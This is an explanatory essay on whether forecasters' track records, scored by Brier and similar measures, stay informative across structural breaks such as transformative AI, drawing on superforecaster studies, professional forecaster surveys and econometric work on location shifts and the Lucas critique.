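# Whether forecasting track records survive structural breaks such as transformative AI

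## What a track record measures and what a structural break is

A forecasting track record is a forecaster's past forecasts, scored against known outcomes. Weather services, intelligence agencies and researchers who test AI systems all keep such records, and people use them to decide which forecasters to believe. Relying on a good record assumes that future questions will be of the same kind as those in the record. A structural break, meaning a lasting change in the process that generates outcomes, can make that assumption false.

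Suppose an adviser, human or machine, has scored well on several thousand ordinary questions, such as whether core inflation will be above 3 percent next month, whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by a tenth, or whether a certain prime minister will leave office before January. Then a war, a pandemic or a new technology changes the conditions that affect prices, protests and governments. The adviser now puts the chance of a banking crisis this year at 10 percent, and a finance minister has to decide how much to rely on that figure.

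### The Brier score

The usual way to score probability forecasts comes from the US Weather Bureau. Under older schemes, forecasters could often improve their scores by misstating their beliefs. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score intended to remove that incentive. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those commonly used now. All scores below use the 0–1 scale, with older figures halved to match.

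Let an event happen with frequency q while the forecaster says p. With probability q the cost is (1−p)², and with probability 1−q it is p². Multiplying out and rearranging gives

expected score = q(1−q) + (p−q)²

The first term depends only on the event's true probability. It is largest when the event is a toss-up and zero when the event is certain or impossible. The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. It is zero only when p = q, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. In Brier's own example, which fits the formula, it rained on three of ten occasions. Somebody who said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.21. Somebody who relied on an outdated climate table and said 20 percent would have scored 0.22, only 0.01 worse, because squaring the ten-point error makes it small.

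Larger gaps between forecast and frequency matter more. If an event happens on 10 percent of occasions, a forecaster who always says 10 percent has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and nobody could do better without further information. If the frequency then jumps to 40 percent and the forecaster keeps saying 10, the expected score becomes 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, which is worse than always saying 50 percent. The 0.24 comes from a less predictable world, since somebody who knew the new frequency exactly would get that score too. The other 0.09 comes from the outdated forecast.

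A break can also improve the score of a forecaster who doesn't adjust to it. If the frequency falls from 10 percent to 1 percent while the forecasts stay at 10 percent, the expected score drops from 0.09 to 0.018, although the forecasts now overstate the risk tenfold.

### Calibration, discrimination and skill

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a forecaster says 30 percent, the event should happen about 30 percent of the time. A forecaster who always says 10 percent is perfectly calibrated as long as the event keeps happening 10 percent of the time, but those forecasts don't help distinguish a dangerous year from a safe one. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that calibrated forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't have to be informative.

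The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that are more likely, which meteorologists call resolution. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* sets out the standard decomposition, in which the Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus the uncertainty in the events themselves. That uncertainty is the base rate (how often events of the kind have happened) times one minus the base rate.

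A raw Brier score reveals little about ability because it also depends on how uncertain the questions are. A score of 0.09 is excellent on questions that are close to toss-ups, but it shows no skill if forecasting the base rate would produce the same score. Skill therefore means improvement over a baseline, usually the percentage by which the forecaster's score is lower than the baseline's. Siegert recommends using as the baseline whatever forecast people would use if the real one were unavailable, and warns that a long-run average is often too easy to beat. His example is a set of forecasts of European summer temperatures for 1983 to 2009, which scored 0.138 on a relative of the Brier score that applies to quantities. The long-run spread of temperatures scored 0.22, so the forecasts improved on it by 37 percent. But summers had been getting warmer, and a simple forecast based on the previous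 summer scored 0.18, which reduces the improvement to 23 percent.

Comparing people on the same questions is another way around the problem, and it is how the best-known group of forecasters, the superforecasters, was chosen. From 2011 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, sponsored a geopolitical forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, which covered 199 questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. After the first year the project put its 60 most accurate forecasters, five from each experimental condition and about the top 2 percent overall, into five elite teams of twelve and called them superforecasters. The term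 now also covers people certified by the company Good Judgment Inc.

In the second year, on forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life, superforecasters averaged about 0.095, ordinary teams with training in probability 0.14, and untrained people working alone 0.195. Some of any one year's lead is luck, but the gap is wide. It was measured on questions from 2012 and 2013, most of which had a horizon of months.

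### Breaks and surprises

Nearly everyone did badly on one of those questions, which asked in September 2011 whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of the year. The best forecasters began near 20 percent, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without incident. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored 0.72, slightly worse than untrained individuals, who scored 0.66. Mellers and colleagues present this as an event that could easily have gone the other way. Events with a 20 percent probability do sometimes happen, so this one doesn't imply that 20 percent was the wrong estimate or that it would be wrong for the next four months.

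That was a surprise, meaning an unusual outcome of an unchanged process. The econometricians Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, use the outcomes that follow to distinguish a surprise from a shift in the process itself. In any distribution with finite variance, an outcome ten standard deviations from the average has a probability of at most 1 in 100, and two independent ones in a row have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. So if the process has not changed, ordinary results should follow an extreme one. If the average has moved, later results will cluster around the new average, and each will look extreme relative to the old one. But the first observation after a break looks the same as a surprise, which is a problem for anybody deciding in real time.

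A location shift is a break that moves the long-run average of a quantity. Hendry and Mizon give the example of the average age at death, which has risen from around 40 to around 80 since the Middle Ages. They also note that the yearly gain in the richer countries has been nearly constant since about 1860, apart from the First World War and the influenza that followed. A forecaster who expected the old average to return would have failed repeatedly, while one who extended the yearly gain would have done well. Whether a series has broken therefore depends partly on which of its features a forecaster relied on.

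Volatility can change while the average stays the same. Suppose a forecaster estimates each month the chance that a price will end more than two standard deviations above its average, and that prices are normally distributed. The chance is about 2.3 percent. If the standard deviation doubles and the threshold stays at the same price, the chance rises to about 16 percent. Forecasts of the average price would be as accurate as before, but forecasts of extremes based on the old rate would be too low by a factor of about seven.

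A change is hardest to notice when it alters which causes matter. A forecaster of banking crises might watch for one warning sign, a falling currency, which is present in half of all cases. Crises follow in 50 percent of cases with the sign and 10 percent of cases without it, and the forecaster gives those probabilities. The forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.17, against 0.21 for a rival who always says 30 percent. Then banks stop borrowing in foreign money and the sign stops predicting crises, which now follow in 30 percent of cases with or without it. The overall frequency of crises hasn't changed, and the forecaster's average forecast still matches it, but the expected score is now 0.25, no better than always saying 50 percent.

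### Transformative AI as a break

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves much to judgment, he also listed more specific conditions, any one of which would probably qualify. They don't require a machine that resembles a human mind. AI might do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It might perform, at a cost near that of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or wages in 2016. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might become the main driver of such a transition.

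People tend to underestimate the size of change Muehlhauser (2019) describes in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the Industrial Revolution moved them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Much of what people call transformative falls short of the Industrial Revolution's impact. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) puts the effects of AI on business, and even its potential to help authoritarian governments suppress dissent, well below that level.

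A change on that scale would be a structural break almost by definition, since Karnofsky chose the two earlier revolutions as examples of permanent change in the nature of civilization. Economic growth illustrates how such a change could affect base rates. According to Hendry and Mizon, income per person grew by a fraction of one percent a year until the Industrial Revolution and now grows by about 2 percent a year in developed economies. Income takes about 230 years to double at 0.3 percent growth but only 35 at 2 percent, so the safe answer to "Will income per person double within fifty years?" changed from no to yes. Transformative AI could also change which causes matter. If machines did most paid work, forecasters could no longer rely on the old link between employment and economic output.

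However, growth stayed low for a long time after the Industrial Revolution began. Muehlhauser suggests that its effects may have been nearly guaranteed by 1810, before most of them had appeared. A forecaster in 1815 could have kept an excellent record on yearly questions while the largest break in recorded economic history was under way.

### What it would mean for a record to survive

The minister's question has at least three versions. Absolute accuracy survives if the forecaster's scores stay about as good as they were. Calibration survives if events given a 10 percent chance still happen about 10 percent of the time. The ranking survives if the forecaster who used to beat the others still does. The examples of the banking-crisis forecaster and the rival who always says 30 percent show that the answers can differ.

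| State of the world | Crisis rate with the sign / without it | Expected score, watching the sign | Expected score, always 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any break | 50% / 10% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Every rate rises by 30 points | 80% / 40% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| The sign stops mattering | 30% / 30% | 0.25 | 0.21 |

When every rate rises, both forecasters lose accuracy and calibration, but the better one stays ahead. When the sign no longer predicts the outcome, the rival moves ahead, with accuracy and calibration unchanged, because the rival never relied on the sign. Accuracy can also worsen without any loss of calibration. A forecaster whose probabilities exactly track a frequency as it rises from 10 to 40 percent remains perfectly calibrated, but the expected score worsens from 0.09 to 0.24.

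Which version matters depends on the use. A minister choosing between two advisers needs only the ranking. A minister deciding whether to pay 20 million for a safeguard against a loss of 100 million needs calibration, because the safeguard is worth buying when the risk is above 20 percent. An adviser who puts the risk at 10 percent when it is really 40 percent will lead the minister to reject the safeguard. Absolute accuracy affects how much to hold in reserve in case the advice is wrong.

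Lost calibration is also easier to repair than lost discrimination. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always restore calibration in principle but cannot improve discrimination. When every rate has risen by 30 points, adding 30 points to each forecast lowers the better forecaster's expected score from 0.29 to 0.20. But estimating the size of the rise requires outcomes from after the break, which are scarce when the minister most needs them.

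### The assumption behind trust in records

Using a track record to predict future accuracy relies on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering past and future questions, along with their forecasts and outcomes, would leave every probability the same. Nobody could then tell from this information alone which questions came early and which came late. Under this assumption, a forecaster's average past score is a fair estimate of their next score, and the share of events given a 10 percent forecast that happened is a fair estimate of the chance that the next such event will happen. Without it, a longer record still measures past performance more precisely, but may not predict future performance.

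Good design can provide only part of this stability. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tests language models every two weeks on 1,000 new questions, drawn equally from nine sources and spread across subjects. Many questions come from fixed templates, such as the one about protests in Niger. This design keeps the wording and mix of topics steady between rounds, but it cannot prevent political change in Niger.

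To trust a forecaster after a break, however, it is enough that their errors are similar before and after it, even if the outcomes are not exchangeable. Someone who notices changes quickly and revises their forecasts may make errors of similar size in both periods, even though events behave quite differently. The superforecasters of 2012 and 2013 averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and it is at least plausible that the habit of revising often would carry over better than any particular base rate.

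Testing that idea requires records that span earlier breaks, and there are far fewer of those. Thousands of questions from one calm decade provide a lot of evidence about forecasting in calm decades, but they may count as only one case, or none, when judging how a forecaster copes with a change in the process.

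## How much lasting skill a record reveals

Even in a world that never breaks, it takes a long record to tell a better forecaster from a luckier one. Take two forecasters who answer the same questions, one of them truly better by 0.02 Brier points on average. On a single question the gap between their scores can be large in either direction. If it varies with a standard deviation of 0.20 from question to question, the average gap over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.20/√n. After 100 questions that is 0.02, as large as the advantage itself, and the worse forecaster will be ahead about one time in six. After 400 questions the standard error is 0.01, so the true gap equals two standard errors, and the worse forecaster will be ahead only about one time in forty. In general,

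questions needed = (2 × standard deviation ÷ true gap)²

so halving the gap to 0.01 quadruples the number to 1,600. Even this is lenient. The observed gap scatters around the true one, and half the time it will fall short of two standard errors. An 80 percent chance of clearing that bar takes about 800 questions.

Larger gaps take fewer questions to detect. At the same spread, the superforecasters' lead of 0.045 over trained teams in 2012 and 2013 would need only about 80. This fits the advice in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) that organisers with enough money should recruit thousands of forecasters, ask 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2 percent. Such a tournament can find people far above the average, but it is too short to rank them reliably against one another.

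### Why correlated questions count for less

The arithmetic assumes independent questions. A forecaster who leans toward "no change" will beat a rival who expects more change on most questions in a quiet year and lose on most of them in a turbulent one, so questions from the same year provide partly overlapping evidence. If the gap between the two forecasters' scores on one question has a correlation of r with the gap on any other, n questions provide as much information as n/(1 + (n−1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 400 questions are equivalent to 80 independent ones, and no number of questions is equivalent to more than 100. With a correlation of 0.05, the limit is 20.

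Good estimates of r are hard to find. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) reports an average correlation of 0.12 between people's forecasts on one event and their forecasts on another, based on more than 1,200 pairs of events in each experimental condition of the Good Judgment Project. This suggests that some people lean mildly in one direction across unrelated topics. The figure doesn't belong in the formula, however, because it is a correlation between forecasts rather than between score gaps.

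Differences in timing and choice of questions also distort comparisons between forecasters. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) distinguishes performance, a forecaster's scores, from skill, the stable ability behind them. Forecasting gets easier as a question's closing date approaches, so someone who answers late can outscore a more skilled person who answered early. Average scores measure skill fairly only if everyone answers the same questions at the same time or the scorer adjusts for the differences.

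### Whether rankings persist

If accuracy were mostly luck, the top forecasters of one year should fall back toward the average in the next. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, report that superforecasters showed no such regression, although some experts had predicted it when the Good Judgment Project informally surveyed them about its plan for elite teams. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, similarly summarise their 2015 research as showing that superforecasters stayed highly accurate year after year, across hundreds of questions on many topics.

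*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), which draws partly on the popular book *Superforecasting*, reports that about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. This is strong persistence, but it implies some regression toward the average, since a forecaster two standard deviations better than average in one year would be expected to be about 1.3 better in the next.

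The two figures are hard to reconcile. If scores in both years followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.65, only about a quarter of the top 2 percent would stay there. A likely reason for the much higher figure is that the project put superforecasters in teams with one another. Teamwork by itself improves accuracy. Among trained forecasters, whom the project assigned at random, Satopää and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.19 for people working alone and 0.14 for people in teams. Better working conditions may have hidden regression to the mean, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the superforecasters would have done without the label. Part of a superforecaster's record therefore reflects the team, and a member who leaves might not keep forecasting as well.

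Professional economists differ from one another much less clearly. In *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?* (2010; journal version 2012), D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan studied 309 participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2009. In many quarters nearly all the participants erred in the same direction, so the researchers divided each person's squared error by that quarter's average to avoid penalising anyone for forecasting in a turbulent period. They then randomly reshuffled each quarter's errors among the participants 1,000 times to see what spread of records luck alone would produce.

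The real spread was close to the reshuffled one, especially at the top. Some of the best records belonged to people who had taken part only a few times. Among the 176 participants with at least ten forecasts, the best forecaster of current-quarter inflation and the best forecaster of year-ahead output beat the range that luck would explain, but the best forecasters of current-quarter output and year-ahead inflation did not. The clearest departure from luck was a small group of very bad forecasters. Once D'Agostino and colleagues removed the worst fifth, they found little evidence of differences among the rest.

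The survey result is weaker evidence of equal ability than it may seem, because the average participant made only twenty forecasts. In the example of the two forecasters, the standard error after twenty questions would be 0.045, more than twice the true gap. The survey also compares professionals who work from much the same public data, whereas the tournament attracted thousands of volunteers of mixed ability. Both findings can be right, because records can distinguish very good forecasters from average ones in a large crowd, and competent professionals from incompetent ones, without distinguishing one competent professional from another.

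A ranking of forecasters may also depend on the period it covers. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, examined the European Central Bank's survey of forecasts for growth, inflation and unemployment. They found lasting differences between participants, but some were relatively more accurate in tranquil conditions and others in volatile ones. Averaging over both kinds of period could make two such forecasters look equal, and a record from calm years alone could favour the one who does worse in volatile years. This is direct evidence that rankings can change with conditions, although not every volatile period is a structural break.

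When records are short, other evidence about a forecaster matters more. Himmelstein and colleagues used two seasons of a later IARPA tournament, which began in 2017, to compare past accuracy with tests of traits such as intelligence as predictors of future accuracy. The tests were useful when there was little past performance to judge, but past performance became the better predictor as results accumulated. If a break makes old results less relevant, a forecaster with thousands of scored questions may be in nearly the same position as one with a short record.

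### Bias, information and noise

Whether a record will carry over depends partly on why it was good. Satopää and colleagues divide the causes of accuracy into bias, information and noise, and illustrate them with a forecaster who must give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. If the forecaster knows neither result, the right answer is 25 percent, with an expected Brier score of 0.19.

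Information is variation in forecasts that follows the outcome. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 0 percent after tails and 50 percent after heads, which improves the expected score to 0.125. Bias is a systematic lean. Someone who sees neither toss and wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time will say 36 percent, for an expected score of 0.20, only slightly worse than always saying the correct 25 percent. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first of the two will also say 0 or 50 percent, but the expected score is 0.25, which is worse than both.

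To estimate the components from real forecasts, Satopää and colleagues model an event as happening when the sum of all the signals that bear on it is above zero. Each forecaster sees some of the relevant signals (information), misreads their average level to some degree (bias), and picks up irrelevant ones (noise). Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean omniscience, and a perfect forecaster would have no bias or noise. They applied the model to yes-or-no questions from the 2011–2015 tournament, using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved, and reworded the outcomes so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. The estimates below come from comparisons covering 140 questions.

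| Group | Brier score | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| Trained teams | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Superforecasters | 0.08 | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

Positive bias means overestimating the chance of change. By the model's estimate, change occurred in about 20 percent of cases, so a forecaster who always gave change a 20 percent chance would have scored about 0.16. The untrained individuals did worse, while the superforecasters did better, scoring half as much.

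Noise was the largest source of error. Across the comparison groups, removing all noise would have cut the Brier score by roughly 50 percent, removing bias by about 25 percent, and supplying all the missing information by about 25 percent. Because the three interact, these figures are averages over the possible orders of removing them. Less noise also accounted for about half of the superforecasters' estimated advantage over trained teams, less bias for about three tenths, and more information for about a fifth. The share for bias is the least certain, because the probability under the model that superforecasters were less biased than trained teams is only 73 percent.

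"Noise" here includes overconfidence. Satopää and colleagues concede that it could also include systematic errors that their model misses, although the model recovered the right values in tests on simulated data. Still, their result changes the usual picture of top forecasters, who seem to succeed more through discipline than through unusual skill at interpreting the news.

### Which parts should carry over

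Nobody has measured these components both before and after a break, so what follows is inference. Low noise seems the most likely to survive one, because ignoring irrelevant news and giving similar answers to similar evidence don't depend on base rates such as how often governments fall. If these habits last, perhaps half of a superforecaster's advantage would last too. However, Satopää and colleagues suggest that training reduced noise partly by teaching people to start from base rates. If forecasters keep using an old base rate after a break has changed it, their forecasts will vary little but center on the wrong number.

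Information is less secure, because a break can turn it into noise even if the forecaster doesn't change. Once a falling currency stopped predicting banking crises, the forecaster who watched for it might as well have been reacting to the wrong coin. How much accuracy a forecaster loses this way depends on how quickly they notice. Mellers and colleagues found that how often people updated their beliefs was the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy, which gives some reason to think that good forecasters would relearn faster than others. So does Atanasov and Himmelstein's observation that accurate forecasters tend to do well on other quantitative and logical tasks.

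Freedom from bias is probably the least likely to carry over, because it depends on a forecaster's general expectations matching one particular world. The superforecasters were nearly unbiased when about one status quo in five changed. If two in five changed and they kept the same average forecast, it would be 20 percentage points too low. Combining forecasts would not help much. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, so an outdated base rate that everyone shares would remain in the average. All of these results come from questions that closed within months, so, as Kokotajlo notes, they are not direct evidence about forecasts of events decades away.

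### Fame for calling a crisis

Having predicted the last break doesn't necessarily show lasting skill. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises their reasoning, people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, so they are over-represented among those who turn out to be right when something extreme happens.

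Suppose crashes come in 5 percent of quarters, and there are 90 careful forecasters and 10 alarmists. A careful forecaster warns of a crash before 5 percent of the quarters that have one and 1 percent of those that don't. For an alarmist, the figures are 50 percent and 40 percent. When a crash comes, on average 4.5 careful forecasters and 5 alarmists will have predicted it, so more than half of the people who become famous for predicting it are alarmists. Yet an alarmist's next warning should raise the estimated chance of a crash only from 5 to 6 percent, while a careful forecaster's should raise it to 21 percent. Telling the two groups apart requires counting their false alarms as well as the crashes they predicted.

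Denrell and Fang supported the argument with two laboratory experiments and with forecasts that professionals had given the *Wall Street Journal*. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) describes these as quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those who were spectacularly right once or twice with contrarian predictions gained a reputation as sages, although they were usually wrong. A writer on Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, objected that the forecasts cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005. This seriously limits what they can show about structural breaks, because the period falls between recessions. The finding concerns unusual outcomes in fairly ordinary years, and someone with a poor record in such years could still be good at foreseeing breaks.

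A record from a calm period can also make the opposite habit, understating small probabilities, look better than it is. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some superforecasters, eager to win, pushed small probabilities toward zero as questions neared their closing dates. A forecaster who believes 5 percent but says 0.5 percent improves their Brier score by 0.0025 on each question where the event doesn't happen and worsens it by about 0.09 where it does. If 5 percent is right, this makes the score worse on average. But over twenty such independent questions, there is a 36 percent chance that none of the events happens and the forecaster scores better than one who said 5 percent.

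Calling several breaks in a row is better evidence of skill than calling one, but the number of people trying matters. If 1,000 people flip coins to decide whether to predict each of five breaks, about 31 (1,000/2⁵) will call all five correctly, and their chance of calling the sixth is still one half. If ten of the 1,000 are instead skilled enough to be right 80 percent of the time, about three of those ten will also have a perfect record, alongside about 31 coin-flippers. Someone with a perfect record then has about a 10 percent chance of being skilled, up from 1 percent, and only a 53 percent chance of getting the next call right. Skill becomes as likely as luck only after ten correct calls in a row.

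### The shortage of breaks

Few careers include ten structural breaks, and answering more ordinary questions does little to make up for that. Suppose one forecaster's lead over another averages 0.02 across all breaks but varies from break to break with a standard deviation of 0.05, because different breaks call for different knowledge. Thousands of independent questions from a single break would measure the lead during that break almost exactly, but would leave the average lead across breaks uncertain by 0.05. If we apply the earlier formula to breaks instead of questions, it takes (2 × 0.05 ÷ 0.02)², or 25, independent breaks for the average lead to equal two standard errors.

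Existing forecasting records cover many questions but few structural breaks. The Good Judgment Project collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, but all within four years. The Survey of Professional Forecasters covers four decades, including the mid-1980s, when output and inflation became much steadier and forecast errors shrank. D'Agostino and colleagues repeated their test separately for the years before and after 1985 and got broadly similar results. Their comparison measures how widely ability varied within each period, not whether the same people stayed ahead. The average survey participant stayed for only five years, so most have a record on just one side of the change.

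## How a break turns a good forecasting method into a bad one

Few people have a record on both sides of a structural break, but anyone can test a forecasting method across one, in theory or on old data. The same method can be among the best before a break and among the worst after it.

### A jump in the average

Suppose a monthly series varies around an average of 2, with independent noise of variance 1. One forecaster always predicts the long-run average. Another predicts that next month's value will equal this month's, which is called the no-change forecast. The usual score is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The long-run average scores 1, because its only error is the noise in the outcome. The no-change forecast scores 2, because this month's value contains noise too.

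Then the average jumps to 6 and stays there. In the first month after the jump, both forecasts are about 4 too low, which adds 4², or 16, to each score. From the second month on, the no-change forecaster predicts a value near 6 and scores 2 again, while the other forecaster keeps scoring 17. The table also includes a compromise method, which forecasts the average of the last four months.

| Forecast | Before the jump | Month 1 after | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 onward |
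|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old long-run average | 1 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Average of last four months | 1.25 | 17.25 | 10.25 | 5.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| No change | 2 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

None of the three methods predicted the jump, but the no-change forecast recovers fastest because it uses the least history. If the average moves by d and the noise has variance s², the old average's expected squared error is d² + s² and the no-change forecast's is 2s². The no-change forecast is therefore more accurate whenever the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the noise.

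A cumulative track record hides this reversal for a while. If 100 calm months came before the jump, the forecaster who uses the old average keeps the better overall record until the eighth month after it. If 1,000 calm months came before, that forecaster stays ahead until the 68th month.

### Why location shifts do lasting damage

The jump in the example is a location shift. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the 1990s that such shifts are the main cause of forecast failure, meaning errors much larger than a model's past performance would suggest. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) contrasts their theory with an older one, which assumes that the model describes the economy well and that the economy's structure will stay about the same. Under those assumptions, the model that best fits the past should forecast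 best. Clements and Hendry assume instead that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies sometimes shift abruptly.

A wrong model alone doesn't make forecasts fail. Suppose an outcome equals 2, plus half the amount by which a credit index exceeds its average, plus noise of variance 1, and that the index has a variance of 4. A forecaster who knows the equation has a mean squared error of 1. One who doesn't know about the index and always forecasts 2 has a mean squared error of 2. But the second forecaster's errors average zero and were just as large in the past, so the track record is still a fair guide to the accuracy of new forecasts.

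If the average outcome shifts from 2 to 6, even the forecaster who knew the exact equation will be 4 too low on average until they replace the 2 in the equation. If instead the effect of credit reverses sign while the averages stay the same, that forecaster's mean squared error rises from 1 to 5, but the errors are as often positive as negative. Location shifts are worse than other breaks in the sense that they produce long runs of errors in the same direction.

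The difference matters less for rankings. After the sign reverses, the forecaster who ignores credit still scores 2 and is now well ahead of the one who understood it, much as the rival overtook the forecaster of banking crises.

Many economic models are especially vulnerable to location shifts because they include a pull toward a long-run equilibrium. A model might assume that half of any gap between the current value and the average closes each month. If the average was 2 and the series has moved permanently to 6, the model keeps forecasting 4. In stable times that pull makes forecasts more accurate, and the data will strongly support it. Clements and Hendry (1998) therefore warn in *Forecasting economic processes* that a model's fit to past data may be a poor guide to its forecasts when its parameters change. Castle and colleagues also note that variables with no causal role can forecast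 better than the real causes when a model is imperfect and averages shift.

### The price of adapting quickly

A common repair is to add the model's latest error to its next forecast. A forecaster who says 2 when the outcome is 6 would add 4 next time and say 6. In this simple case, the correction turns the long-run average into the no-change forecast and raises its error in calm months from 1 to 2. Castle and colleagues compare such corrections to insurance because they make forecasts less accurate in normal times but more accurate after a break.

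Whether protection against breaks reduces a forecaster's total error depends on how often breaks come. Suppose that a forecaster without it needs five months to recognise a jump of 4 and replace the old average. Each jump then adds 5 × 16 = 80 to that forecaster's total squared error. A protected forecaster adds only 16 per jump, but also adds 1 every month. Protection therefore reduces total error if such jumps come more often than about once every 64 months. A track record from a calm decade would include the extra monthly error but none of the savings from handling jumps faster.

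British data from the financial crisis give a real example. Castle and colleagues fitted models of economic growth to data from 1958 to 2007 and forecast annual growth one quarter ahead from early 2008 to mid-2011. They similarly forecast the unemployment rate one year ahead from 2009 to 2014. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points. The standard model forecasts several related variables together from their recent values. Its differenced version starts from the latest values and uses the model only to forecast changes from them.

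| Method | Growth, 2008–11 | Unemployment, 2009–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 2.04 | 0.90 |
| Standard model adjusted for past breaks | 2.62 | 0.79 |
| Standard model, differenced | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Adjusted model, differenced | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| No change | 1.61 | 1.00 |

The standard models fitted the earlier growth data more closely than the adaptive methods did, but forecast the recession less accurately. The model adjusted for past breaks was the least accurate of all the methods tested on growth and the most accurate on unemployment. Unemployment did not undergo a location shift in those years, so the adaptive methods' protection against shifts reduced their accuracy without any benefit. In two earlier periods when unemployment did shift, 1944–49 and 1975–80, the adaptive methods were more accurate for unemployment too.

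The best forecasts of growth came from a simple model based on growth's own past, corrected by adding its latest error to its next forecast. This correction cut the model's error from 1.65 to 0.98, the lowest of any method. The no-change forecast, which uses no model, was barely better than the uncorrected model. The samples are small, with 14 quarters for growth and six years for unemployment, and the growth data were published in July 2011, so they include revisions that nobody had in 2008. Where methods have similar errors, their ranking could easily be luck. The gap between the standard models and their differenced versions is harder to attribute to luck, because it is large for growth and reverses for unemployment, as the theory implies.

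Forecasting the break would be better than recovering from it, but it is much harder. According to Castle and colleagues, the break must be predictable from information that is available in time and already in the model, the forecaster must have a way to choose the right model, and the resulting forecasts must be accurate enough to use.

### The Lucas critique

Some breaks happen because people respond to a policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy can stop holding when the policy changes, because it depends on people's expectations, which will change too. A model's forecasts of a new policy's effects are therefore unreliable, even if the model has an excellent record under the old policy.

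The standard illustration is the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be higher when unemployment is lower. Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. For decades inflation has varied around 2 percent, and everybody expects 2. A forecaster who studies the data will find that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

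and will forecast well with this equation for as long as expectations stay at 2. A government then asks what would happen if it raised inflation to 6 percent. The equation's answer is 3 percent unemployment. At first that is right, because the extra inflation surprises people. Once they have learned to expect 6, unemployment goes back to 5 percent, and the equation that fits the data becomes

unemployment = 8 − 0.5 × inflation

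The slope is the same, but the constant has moved from 6 to 8. In this example, the change in policy causes a location shift in the relationship, and the old equation's forecasts are always 2 points too low. The forecaster needed to know how people form expectations, but the data contained no information about this because expectations had never moved.

Economists worried about something like this long before Lucas. Castle and colleagues cite an October 1941 warning by Shoup, Friedman and Mack that relations which held in 1935–39 might no longer exist at all. The usual response to the Lucas critique is to build structural models, meant to describe the preferences and constraints behind people's behaviour, in the hope that these will stay the same when policy changes. Such models may help with policy advice, but they offer no general protection against breaks. Hendry and Mizon (2012) point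 out that structural models play a major role at most central banks, yet almost none of them forecast the financial crisis and the recession that followed.

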